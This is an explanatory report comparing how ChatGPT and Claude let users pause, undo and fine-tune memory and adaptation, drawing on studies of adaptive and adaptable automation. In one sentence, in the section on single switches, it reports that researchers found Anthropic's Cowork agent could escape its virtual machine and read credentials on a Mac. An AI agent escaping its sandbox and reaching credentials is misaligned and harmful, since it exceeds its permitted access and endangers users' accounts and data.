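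In ChatGPT, the illness may influence Saturday's answer. Tuesday's chat was still in the history on Friday, so ChatGPT may have created a memory from it, though it automatically selects what is relevant and doesn't retain every detail. Choosing "Delete and turn off memory" on Monday would not have prevented this, because it erases what ChatGPT remembered up to Monday and Tuesday's chat came later.

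If the user chose to pause Claude's memory, all memories from before Monday are available again on Saturday, but Tuesday's chat is not included. The default setting for sensitive topics would probably have kept the illness out of memory even without a pause. Turning that setting on later would not add Tuesday's chat, because it applies only to what the user says from then on.

The illness could still come up in another way. On a paid plan with search on, Claude can find Tuesday's chat if the user asks something like "What did we discuss this week?" The illness would then be part of Saturday's conversation. If the user has allowed sensitive topics, Claude could save it from there, because updates draw on the current conversation, including Claude's replies. The rule about paused chats does not clearly prevent this. Anthropic says Claude shows a notice whenever it saves something sensitive,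 so the user would have a chance to delete the entry.

What the user did with Tuesday's chat matters as much as the switch.

| Tuesday's chat | ChatGPT on Saturday | Claude on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, still in the history | May have a memory of the illness | No memory of it, but search can find the chat on a paid plan |
| Ordinary chat, deleted on Thursday | No chat left to learn from | No chat left to find |
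| Temporary or incognito chat | Nothing to learn from unless the user saved the chat | Nothing to find |

In the United States, ChatGPT users can connect medical records and fitness data. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use this data in any conversation where it is relevant and the user allows it. The data does not create memories directly, and its permission setting is separate from the memory switch. If a connected record contained the diagnosis, ChatGPT might still have access to it on Saturday even if the user had deleted Tuesday's chat. Disconnecting the source removes the synced data within 30 days but leaves anything already said in a chat.

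Each company's rule suits some users. Someone who switched memory off because it kept mentioning an old job may be glad that ChatGPT can catch up on a week of work, while someone who did so to discuss an illness will prefer that Claude leaves that period out. Leaving it out is the better default because the mistakes it causes are easier to fix. A user can tell the assistant about the missing week in a few sentences, but may not discover that it has learned about the illness until an answer mentions it, perhaps with someone else looking at the screen. A product could also ask, when memory is switched back on, whether to include the chats from the pause.

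### Why undo is harder than reset

A reset is simple to specify because the result is always *m*₀. To undo one event, the system has to work out what that event changed, and later entries may depend on it.

Suppose a user tells the assistant in March that their daughter has a nut allergy. In April the user asks for a restaurant, and the assistant leaves out the Thai places because of the allergy entry. The user picks an Italian restaurant from the list, and the assistant records that the family prefers Italian food. In May a doctor finds that the daughter was never allergic.

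If the user deletes the allergy entry, the preference for Italian food remains. That preference is based on a choice made when the false allergy limited the options, but its wording doesn't show the connection. The assistant may keep suggesting Italian restaurants for years. A reset would remove the mistake, along with everything useful the assistant had learned.

To undo the March conversation exactly, the system would have to restore the model from before that conversation and reapply all the later updates. But the later chats already contain the conversation's effects. In April the user chose from a list without Thai restaurants, so replaying that chat would produce the same preference. The system has no record of what they would have chosen from the full list. An exact undo is therefore often impossible. A realistic substitute is to find every entry that drew on the allergy, then delete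 it or ask the user whether it is still true.

This requires a record of where each entry came from. Under a reply, ChatGPT can list chats, memories and files that contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Some accounts also have a version history of saved memories. Restoring an old version would bring back the notes as they stood in February, without anything ChatGPT had saved since.

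ChatGPT's memories are now harder to trace to the chats they came from, because one entry can combine several chats and a background process rewrites entries over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Deleting the chat in which the user planned the trip may not remove the entry if other chats also mention the trip.

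Claude's earlier memory came closer to offering an undo. It kept a summary of the user's chats, updated every 24 hours, and deleting a conversation removed its content from the summary. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with individual entries that Claude updates during a conversation (*Release notes*, 2026). New information is now available in the next chat, but deleting a conversation no longer removes the entries that came from it, so users must find and delete those themselves. A small number of organisations still have the older version.

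Undo can also conflict with privacy. To reverse the effects of one conversation, a system needs old versions of the user model and a detailed history of what caused each change. Someone who wants the system to forget an illness may want those records deleted too. If a product deleted them after a while, people could undo recent mistakes but not older ones.

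## One switch for everything or a switch for each behaviour

Someone who dislikes only the imagined assistant's softened tone gets little from a control that pauses everything. Besides deciding what a switch stops, designers have to decide how much of the system it covers. They can divide control at four levels:

- The whole system: one switch stops all four of the assistant's adaptive behaviours.
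- One behaviour: the user turns off reminders and keeps the rest.
- One context: the assistant uses remembered facts in personal chats but not in a work project.
- One occasion: the user turns memory off for a single conversation.

These levels can be combined. For example, a Claude user who turns memory off for one chat controls one behaviour on one occasion. Claude also has an account-wide memory switch and, for each project, a switch called "Use account memory" that can keep the project's memory separate from the rest. The most detailed control would require a switch for each behaviour in each context. The imagined assistant has four behaviours, so someone with five projects would have 20 switches.

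When the levels disagree, the design needs a rule for which one wins. In Claude, "off" wins. On a company account, memory works in a chat only if the company, the member and the chat all have it on:

active = company × member × chat, where on = 1 and off = 0.

Anthropic doesn't let company owners turn memory on for individual members, and the option for single chats disappears if the account's memory is off, so memory is never on where people have refused it. But someone who wants memory only occasionally has to leave it on for the account and turn it off in almost every chat. *Per-Conversation Toggle for Memory and Chat History Context*, a feature request to OpenAI, proposed that each new chat start with the account's setting and let the user override it.

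### What people give up with a single switch

With one switch for everything, a user who dislikes one behaviour must either turn them all off or put up with it. Let *v*ᵢ be the value of behaviour *i* to the user, negative if they would rather not have it. One switch gives the user at most max(0, Σ*v*ᵢ). Separate switches give Σmax(0, *v*ᵢ), before counting the effort of setting them.

Suppose three behaviours are worth 2 points each to a user and the softened tone is worth −3. With one switch, the user leaves everything on and gets 3 points, instead of the 6 they would get with separate switches. If the tone is worth −7, they turn everything off and lose the 6 points from the other three behaviours. The two designs are equally good only when a user likes all the behaviours or dislikes them all.

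A ChatGPT user described a similar loss in a forum post, *Basically the opposite of temporary chat*. As the user's chats accumulated, ChatGPT's answers kept returning to earlier conversations, including one dead end. Turning memory off brought back new suggestions, but the user still wanted new chats to be added to memory for later. The available setting stopped ChatGPT from both drawing on memory and adding to it, so the user left memory off.

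One post cannot show how common this is. In *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) analysed 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant and surveyed 286 people. Their emphasis on user control is a good reason to offer controls, but weaker evidence for giving each behaviour its own switch.

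Companies can also create the problem by connecting two products. On 25 August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's chat memory to its agent, Cowork. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reported that people could not keep memory on in chat and off in Cowork. Some people would want that split because Cowork can act on their behalf. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that Cowork operates on the user's machine, and that researchers found in July that it could escape its virtual machine and read credentials on a Mac.

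By late November, Anthropic had partly closed this gap. Users can turn memory off for a single Cowork task, and tasks that run on the user's computer don't use memory. But Anthropic describes no setting that keeps memory on in chat and off for all Cowork tasks in the cloud. Someone who wants this has to turn memory off for each cloud task, and can't change the setting once the task starts.

ChatGPT's temporary chats turned off memory and saved history together. In *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, zhuxioangkai asked for a chat that would stay in the history without using memory or adding to it, and a forum reply confirmed that ChatGPT had no such option. OpenAI has since let people personalise temporary chats, save them and lock regular ones.

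| Uses memory? | Adds to memory? | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat |
| Yes | No | Locked chat, hidden from the regular history | No such setting |
| No | Yes | Unpersonalised temporary chat, saved at the end | No such setting |
| No | No | No such setting | Chat with memory off |

ChatGPT still lacks the combination that zhuxioangkai wanted. Saving an unpersonalised temporary chat and then locking it would not work reliably, because locking does not remove what OpenAI's system has already remembered. ChatGPT better serves the user who kept memory off, because a temporary chat can now start without memories and add to them once it is saved.

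### What more switches cost

The usual objection to fine control is that it creates more combinations of settings than anyone can compare. With *n* independent on–off switches there are 2*ⁿ* combinations, so ten switches make 1,024 and the 20 switches above make more than a million.

However, this number overstates the user's work. If the switches really are independent, a person can consider them one at a time, so ten switches require ten decisions. Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Say It or Grab It?*, gave people wearing a mixed-reality headset a menu for three floating panels. Each panel had four possible anchors, such as the wearer's head or a fixed spot in the room, and three distances. That makes 12 options per panel and 1,728 combinations, yet the median participant made only seven menu selections in six trials. Participants could also drag panels by hand, and they rated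 adapting the panels this way as easy (a median of 6 out of 7).

The length of the menu was a bigger problem. In pilot tests, Elahimanesh and colleagues also included controls for visibility, grid positions and panels that blocked the view. The menu quickly became more complex and slower to use, so they removed these controls.

People also tend to leave settings alone once they have chosen them. In an earlier headset experiment by Belo and colleagues, participants set up their panels at the start and changed them later in only 6 of 57 cases. Elahimanesh and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the settings took more effort than people thought it was worth. The first choice may also have been good enough, but a switch that people set once won't adjust when their needs change during the day.

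Separate switches become a problem for users when one affects another. Turning off saved memories in ChatGPT also turns off chat history, so a user cannot keep only the history. Some features also need several settings on at once. The yearly recap requires both saved memories and chat history, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

Dependencies of this kind reduce the number of combinations. If each of ten switches worked only if the one before it was on, only 11 of the 1,024 combinations would remain. But the switches would be harder to understand, because turning off the first would also turn off the other nine.

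Two switches with the same label can also control different features. Claude's account-wide memory switch doesn't affect searches of past chats, but the "Memory" switch for a single chat also stops that chat from searching them. This makes sense because a search could bring back facts the user wanted to leave out, but someone who has learned what "Memory" means in one place will misunderstand it in the other. A product could prevent this by listing next to the switch everything else it turns off.

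### Settings for tone and personality

ChatGPT has the most detailed tone controls among the products discussed here, and they show both the benefits and the drawbacks of that detail. Users choose a base style, which OpenAI calls a personality: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added four finer settings in December 2025, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. The four settings allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or 567 with the seven personalities.

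The finer settings let users change the assistant's manner without changing the content of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, choosing less warmth makes answers more emotionally neutral but keeps them as long and complete as before. Some content is also unaffected by the choice of personality. For example, a user who has chosen Friendly and asks for code still gets ordinary code.

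These settings let users change ChatGPT's tone, but they do not stop it from adapting. "Default" returns a characteristic to its standard level and is not an off switch. The personality applies across all chats, so someone who likes Cynical for brainstorming has to change it, or give an instruction in the chat, before asking for help with a condolence letter.

A saved memory can also override the chosen style. If ChatGPT has saved a memory that someone prefers serious, professional answers, they may not get the jokes they expect from the Quirky personality. They could try several personalities without discovering that the cause is an old entry in a different menu. Showing which setting shaped the tone of an answer would help more than adding another option.

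### Learners who wanted adaptation and authority over it

Some people want the system to adapt by itself and also want to decide how it adapts. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a design workshop with 18 graduate students at a European technical university. The students worked on programming or writing tasks with ChatGPT, first on its own and then with ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on each prompt and encourages the student to think before delegating.

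The comments often didn't fit the situation. One student had finished a program and wanted help with a small formatting error, but ChatWise still showed a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another followed its advice to break a problem into steps, and ChatWise then treated the step-by-step requests as too direct. A third complained that the comments were generic and should take experience into account.

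Most students wanted ChatWise to adapt automatically to their expertise and task, but they also wanted to control how it adapted and how its picture of them changed. One group proposed an experience-level setting with like and dislike buttons. Another wanted settings for the detail, tone and format of the feedback. A third suggested a small toggle or marker beside the prompt that would expand into fuller advice on request.

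Fan and colleagues report what students asked for in a single workshop, but nobody tested whether the students would use these settings. The students had backgrounds in AI, interface design or learning technology, and their brainstorming cards included "learner customization". The workshop is stronger evidence that a person can hold the two wishes together than that most people do. The wishes are compatible if the user sets the limits and the system makes routine adjustments within them, but the controls must take little effort to use.

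### Presets and plays

A preset reduces the effort by setting several options at once. ChatGPT's personalities are presets, and the students' experience level would be another. OpenAI illustrates each personality with sample answers but gives no evidence that people who choose one get a tone that suits them better. Presets are probably most useful as a starting point that people can then correct, as the headset study hints. Its participants gave a median of 3 out of 7 when asked how much they would like to use the menu of ready-made options alone, and 5 when they could also adjust panels by hand.

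Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a more flexible idea in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). It borrows from team sports, where a coach calls a named play and each player knows what to do. The person and the machine share a model that divides a task into smaller tasks. The person can call a whole play and leave the details to the machine, or specify some of the smaller tasks themselves. Their prototype, Playbook, planned missions for uncrewed aircraft.

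For the imagined assistant, a play called "deadline week" might shorten answers, hold back all reminders except medical ones and leave memory on. The user makes one decision instead of three, and can still change the reminder rule without affecting the other two settings.

In related experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2005, people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They performed best when they could use both automated plays and manual control, although having both slightly increased their workload. The game was short and had a clear score, and a chat assistant may not have a comparable set of recurring tasks to build plays from.

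### Controls beside the thing they change

People are more likely to use a setting when they see it at the moment they need it. Elahimanesh and colleagues cite an experiment by Banovic and colleagues in which showing customisation options in context substantially increased how often people used them. A visible control also lets people see that the system is adapting, even if they never open a settings menu.

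ChatGPT users may be able to mark a past chat or file as not relevant, or correct a saved memory, from the list of sources under a reply, without going to the settings. This puts the control next to the answer the user has just found wrong.

Claude shows a crossed-out memory icon beside the title of a chat that has memory off, and no icon when memory is on. Users cannot change the setting once a chat begins, so someone who notices halfway through that memory is on has to start a new chat to turn it off.

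### Rules in ordinary language

Another way to avoid a long menu is to let people say what they want. Elahimanesh and colleagues built ConverseMR, which lets someone wearing a headset control floating panels with requests such as "Anchor the control panel to my head". The wearer double-pinches and then speaks. A language model converts the request into goals and constraints and estimates its confidence in the interpretation. If confidence is above 80%, the system applies the change and reports how it interpreted the request. Otherwise, it can ask a question first. The system keeps following the instruction as the wearer moves around, until they revise or undo it.

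The researchers first asked 19 people how they would tell such panels to behave. They then tested the system with 24 people aged 21 to 31, who searched boxes for the right key while handling interruptions such as a simulated phone call. Each person completed six trials with dragging and the menu, six with voice, and six with both. The table gives medians. The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 7, and the last row excludes dragging, which the researchers did not count.

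| Measure | Dragging and menu | Voice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use it in future | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Felt in control | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Time spent correcting mistakes (lower is better) | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Changes made per person | 7 | 18 | 11 |

Voice alone was no better than the manual controls on any of the eight usability ratings, and participants spent significantly more time correcting mistakes when using it. They clearly preferred having both. Some of that preference may come from practice, because everyone used the combination last.

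Of the 24 participants, 23 preferred the manual controls for small changes and 21 preferred voice for complex ones. Once voice was available, 13 never opened the menu, which suggests that ordinary language can replace many of its switches. Dragging remained useful because exact positions are hard to describe in words.

After 64% of the 781 spoken commands that produced a result, the participant's next command replaced or refined the same panel's behaviour. Participants could make these changes because they saw the result immediately. A person who tells a chat assistant "don't learn from my work chats" sees nothing change, and might not discover a misunderstanding for months. Even with visible panels, one participant complained that the system said it was doing things it had not done.

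The study also gives less support to standing rules than to simple commands. In the interviews, 21% of the descriptions included a condition, such as showing a panel only when a call arrived, compared with 3% of the commands in the voice trials. People may think of such rules when they have time to reflect but rarely state them during a task.

ConverseMR also multiplies the weight of earlier instructions by 0.95 with each new command, so after 14 more commands an instruction has less than half its original weight. This works well for the position of a recipe in a kitchen, but a rule such as "never mention my health" should hold until the user withdraws it. An assistant that accepts rules in ordinary language should therefore list the rules in force, so that users can check how it interpreted them and delete any they no longer want.

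### Agent memory within a few clicks

Some researchers want regulators to require controls of this kind. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 systems in which AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, and identifies six interface features that the law could require. One is memory that users can inspect, correct, add to and delete. Developers could discourage people from using this feature by placing it deep in a menu, so the paper suggests regulating how many clicks it takes to reach.

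Another feature would let users write their own rules, for example about when an agent must ask for approval. These rules would override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agents may misapply ambiguous rules, and that systems would have to detect malicious ones, such as a rule that disables built-in safeguards.

A regulator can easily check a limit on clicks, but the limit may not reflect the effort that matters. Deleting a remembered topic through Claude's settings takes about five selections: Settings, Your Claude, Manage, the topic and Delete. A user can also tell Claude in a chat to forget it, which takes no clicks. Finding every entry that mentions the subject is harder, and reaching a long list in fewer clicks does little to help with that. Feng and colleagues did not test their proposals with users, and they recommend checking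 any new rule for unintended effects. A better test would have people find and correct a particular wrong fact, then measure how many succeed and how long it takes.

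## Whether the system or the user should start an adaptation

Even a one-click control takes some attention. The user has to notice that a change would help, decide which one to make, and make it, often when they are too busy to think about settings. Vogl and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that adjusting automation by hand gives pilots an extra task, which can be intrusive when they are already overtaxed. A system that starts the change itself saves this effort, but it may act on a wrong estimate or surprise someone who was relying on it to stay the same.

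The imagined chat assistant could fail whether the user or the system starts the adaptation. Someone rushing for a train would like short answers but is unlikely to open a settings menu first. If the assistant shortens its answers by itself, it may do so when the user has time for a full explanation, and the user may not notice that anything is missing.

### Asking first and undoing afterwards

Several designs fall between adaptation started by the system and adaptation started by the user. The system can propose a change and wait for approval, announce a change and go ahead unless the user vetoes it, or make the change and let the user undo it. These designs differ most when the user does nothing, because the change then goes ahead in the last two but not in the first.

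A rough calculation shows when each design makes sense. Suppose the system detects an occasion for a change and is right with probability *p*. A change that was needed brings a benefit *b*. Answering a proposal costs the user *a*. An unwanted change does harm *h* before the user notices it, and undoing it costs *u*. If users start the change themselves, they notice the need with probability *q* and spend effort *e*. The average value per occasion is then:

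- User starts the change: *pq*(*b* − *e*)
- System asks first: *pb* − *a*
- System acts and the user can undo: *pb* − (1 − *p*)(*h* + *u*)

Asking first is better than acting first when *a* is smaller than (1 − *p*)(*h* + *u*). Suppose the system is right nine times out of ten and answering its question causes the user 1 point of trouble. If an unwanted change causes 4 points in total, acting first causes an average of 0.4 points per occasion, so the system shouldn't ask. An answer that is too short is an example, because the user can ask for more. If an unwanted change causes 30 points, acting first causes an average of 3, so the system should ask. A medical appointment reminder on a shared screen could cause that much trouble, since nobody can undo what a colleague has read.

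The calculation assumes that people judge proposals correctly and notice unwanted changes, which they don't always do. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of US Air Force experiments in which one person supervised several simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one experiment, people took longer to plan routes when the software did more of the work, because they spent time checking its imperfect suggestions. Answering a proposal therefore includes judging it, which may take much longer than a click.

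People can also stop checking. In a later experiment in the series, participants with a highly automated route planner became complacent and missed errors, including one that came after a run of correct routes. Someone who approves everything is still interrupted by each question but gets little protection from it. Asking about every small adaptation probably encourages this habit, so it is better to ask only about changes that would be hard to reverse.

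People may also differ in which design they prefer. In another of the Air Force experiments, participants could choose how far to automate the analysis of images. Ruff and Calhoun report that highly extraverted people tended to choose the level at which the software went ahead unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose a level at which it needed their consent. An assistant could let people decide for themselves with a setting that offers "ask me first" and "go ahead unless I object".

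The system and the user can also share control within a single adaptation. An operator who switches between two aircraft's cameras can lose track of where the second camera is pointing. The Air Force researchers built a display that zoomed out from the first view to a point high above the second aircraft, then zoomed in again. One version ran by itself and stayed at the high point for two seconds. In the other, the operator could look around from there and press a button to continue. The results favoured the version with the button. But this version also let people look around for as long as they liked, and the researchers note that a longer automatic pause might work as well.

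### Menus and toolbars

For office software, the best-known direct comparison is *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* by Findlater and McGrenere (2004). They had 27 people select commands from menus with a separate section of four items at the top. In the static menu, these items never changed. In the adaptive menu, the software chose them from the commands the person had used recently and often, and in the adaptable menu, the person chose them.

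People were significantly faster with the static menu than with the adaptive one, but most preferred the adaptable menu. The experiment measured only a short period of assigned work. A static menu has an advantage when the same commands remain useful throughout, but over several months someone's work may change enough that a fixed selection no longer fits.

The quality of the system's guesses matters too. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos and colleagues (2008) varied two properties of an adaptive toolbar. Accuracy was how often the toolbar contained the command the person needed next, and predictability was how easily the person could work out which commands it would contain. Improvements in both made people more satisfied. Greater accuracy also made them faster and led them to use the adaptive part more, and it affected performance more than predictability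 did.

This result weakens the argument from predictability but does not refute it. The toolbar copied commands into an extra area and left the originals in their usual places, so people could ignore a bad guess and work as before. When an assistant rewrites its only answer in a softer tone, the user doesn't have the original to use instead. Adding something new is safer than replacing something familiar, and it makes who starts the change less important.

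### Direct comparisons in supervision and control

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared adaptive and adaptable automation by having each participant use both in the same simulation of several uncrewed aircraft. In the adaptive trials, the software raised or lowered the automation of the image-analysis task according to how well the person was performing. In the adaptable trials, the person could change the level at any time from a window on the screen.

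Ruff and Calhoun report that when people set the level themselves, they did slightly better at a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyse the images. The researchers suggest that choosing the level kept people involved and alert to the unexpected, while managing it slowed them down. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so readers can't tell from it which effect matters more.

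Sauer and colleagues (2012) made a similar comparison using simulated process control, the kind of work plant operators do. They assigned each of 36 people to one of three designs and tested them in quiet and in noise. In the first design, the software changed the level of automation in response to events. In the second, the software changed it in response to the person's performance. In the third, the person changed it. No design was clearly better for performance, but people who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident.

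The same experiment suggests that what triggers a change can matter as much as who starts it. Participants reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when the software responded to their performance than with either of the other designs. Johnson suggests that people may feel corrected by such a trigger, and may worry about "being taken over" when their performance drops. The imagined assistant could cause a similar reaction if it simplified its explanations whenever the user made a mistake.

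People can also value control they rarely use. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design*, ran the same online experiment with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that only analysed information, some had automation that also supported decisions, and some could switch between the two. The third group rarely switched, but having the option could increase their sense of autonomy and led to high satisfaction, without harming performance or increasing workload.

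Rieth and colleagues found a benefit to having the switch that click counts would miss, so a product team relying on those counts might conclude that nobody needed it. But the researchers compared adaptable automation with static automation, so their results don't show how people would have felt about a system that switched by itself and allowed them to overrule it.

Designers can also reduce the effort of user-started control. The Air Force researchers tested a control called the "noodle", a bendable line on the map that extended from the nose of an aircraft. The operator shaped it with the stick and throttle to set the aircraft's path for the near future. Ruff and Calhoun report that this typically took less than a minute, and they estimate that it would require 90% less attention than flying the path by hand. They based the estimate on a small experiment and a hypothetical flight time.

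### When the system is right to start by itself

The case for system-started adaptation is strongest when the person who needs help cannot ask for it. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested this with 31 people in a driving simulator. Six times per drive, participants had to change a CD when they heard a beep, which forced them to look away from the road while an eye tracker followed their gaze.

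Each person drove under three conditions. In the first, they steered throughout. In the second, called "backup", they steered until they had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds, when the software took over. It returned control after they had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the third, called "forced", the software steered while the driver was watching the road and handed over the steering when the driver looked away. Some cars with partial automation also return control to inattentive drivers, to discourage them from relying on the automation too much.

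The table gives medians.

| Measure | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, only while the person steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Self-rated workload (0–100%) | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The backup improved every measure compared with manual driving. The forced condition had the lowest average error only because the software steered 76% of the time. When the software handed over to a distracted driver, the car strayed further than it did with the backup. This was partly due to a design flaw, because the steering wheel did not move with the automation and the car could jerk to a new angle at the handover.

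These results support a system that takes over from a distracted driver, but they don't show whether drivers could have switched the automation on themselves, because Cabrall and colleagues didn't test this. Three participants commented that they would have preferred to do so. That might have worked well in this experiment, because the beep announced each distraction and participants could have pressed a button before reaching for the CD. On a real road, drivers often don't know that they are about to be distracted.

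Participants also looked away from the road more when they had the backup, apparently because they trusted the software to steer. This did no harm in a simulator with no other traffic and automation that never failed, but with a less reliable system the same behaviour would be misuse.

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tried to detect overload directly from the brain activity of 12 students who were finishing a three-year course in air traffic control. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain signals (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and software used the previous 30 seconds of signals to classify their workload as high or low. The researchers had trained it on each student's signals from one easy and one hard exercise, and it classified those exercises correctly about 75% of the time.

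When the software detected high workload, it simplified the radar screen. It showed only critical alarms, hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings easier to notice. Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios that started easy and ended hard, one with these changes available and one without.

The changes came on significantly more often in the hard part. Students responded faster in the scenario with adaptation than in the one without (p = 0.045), and their EEG workload score in the hard part was lower (p = 0.04). They also rated their workload lower, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

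The evidence is encouraging but limited. With only 12 people, results this close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05 could easily change in a second experiment. The EEG score is also not an independent measure of success, because it triggered the changes. Aricò and colleagues compared the adaptation only with no adaptation. A screen that stayed simple throughout, or a button that simplified the screen on request, might have worked as well without electrodes.

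The Air Force experiments show why such comparisons matter. In two of them, people did better when the level of automation in image analysis changed with their performance than when it stayed fixed. In the first, they also preferred the changing version and felt it reduced their workload. These results could mean that the software recognised when people needed help, or that the changes helped simply by breaking up the routine.

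Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested that explanation with 24 people in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The automation level still followed performance for one group, but for the other it changed after set amounts of time, regardless of performance. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. An experiment this small could have missed a real difference, and the level changed more often in the performance-based group. Still, the result means that an advantage over static automation does not prove that the system's estimate of the person was accurate.

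The same series provides some indirect evidence that surprising users can harm their performance. Participants had to assign tasks to aircraft and then plan new routes, and the researchers set the level of automation for each job separately. People generally did better when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that people in the mixed arrangement lost track of what the software was doing. If so, frequently adjusting the automation of individual tasks could cancel out the intended benefit. However, the researchers chose the levels in advance, and users might find it easier to remember adjustments they made themselves.

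### Why a meta-analysis and a review can disagree

Two recent overviews seem to reach different conclusions. Johnson pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation helped. Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, favours automation that people adjust themselves and calls it the "forefront of human-automation teaming".

Johnson reports each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that adaptive automation did better.

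| Outcome | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated, but wider |

These figures compare adaptive automation with static automation or manual control, not with adaptable automation. The meta-analysis also counts a system as adaptive whether the system or the user starts the change, so some of the benefit may come from designs that Calhoun would recommend. Suppose people score 50 with static automation, 55 when the system adapts and 58 when they adjust it themselves. Both flexible designs beat static automation, as Johnson's method would show, but a direct comparison between them would favour user control.

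The two sides of the debate also tend to emphasise different measures. The case for system-started change relies mainly on workload and on performance when demand is high. User-started change does better on confidence, perceived autonomy and, in the experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, alertness to a secondary task. Designers who prioritise different measures can reasonably reach different conclusions.

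Johnson found the largest benefits in fast, high-risk work such as aviation and controlling military aircraft, and smaller ones in simpler tasks where static automation already did well. People who use a chat assistant to plan dinner are rarely overloaded the way a pilot is. They have time to answer a question or change a setting, so the main argument for letting the system act first is weaker for them.

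The pooled figures also warrant caution because they are all rounded and the paper gives no statistics on how much results varied between studies. The paper doesn't identify the 35 studies, and its reference list has only 22 entries, some of them books and reviews, so nobody can check the calculation from the paper alone. Johnson recorded whether the system or the user had authority over each change but doesn't report separate effects for the two.

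Johnson recommends a compromise in which the system normally acts by itself and the user can override it quickly. The system should also display what it has changed and why, and in some cases it could ask "I can step in now, shall I?" The evidence on triggers supports part of this advice. Systems that responded to the person's state showed the largest benefits, while those that responded to performance showed the smallest and least consistent. But the experiments described here did not test the compromise against a purely adaptable system, so its advantage over user control remains a reasonable guess.

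### How well people judge when they need help

User-started adaptation works only if people can tell when they need it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two experiments on explanations. Students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was right 80% of the time.

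The software could explain its advice briefly or fully. The brief version showed how much weight the software gave each of the three factors. The fuller version also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, how it had calculated the scores, and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. An attentive student could see from this that the software had left out the rain.

Every student completed 50 missions with the brief version, 50 with the fuller version and 50 in which they could choose. The researchers expected choice to help, because people who had asked for information would be more likely to read it carefully.

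| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| When they chose | Before seeing the advice, after a six-second preview of the mission | At any time during the mission, with the brief version as the default |
| Missions with the fuller version | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| People who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| People who used both versions | 57 | 55 |

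Across the two experiments, people chose the fuller explanation on 41% of missions, even though it appeared immediately and added little clutter. They were no more accurate when they could choose than when they always saw the brief version or always saw the fuller one.

Accuracy here needs a careful definition. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that someone accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. A person who simply agrees more often will raise both. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore used a measure called sensitivity:

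*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity rises only when people get better at telling good advice from bad.

In the first experiment, students accepted 88% of correct advice with the brief explanation, 91% when they could choose and 92% with the fuller one. The higher rates are not clear evidence of improvement, because students had also become more inclined to agree with the software in general. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and sensitivity did not differ significantly. The second experiment also found no significant overall difference in sensitivity, and no difference in the rejection of wrong advice.

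Students in the first experiment rated their workload higher after the missions in which they chose, even though that part of the experiment was half as long as the part without a choice. In the second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, the difference was not significant. People in the second experiment trusted the software slightly more when they could choose than when they always had the brief version.

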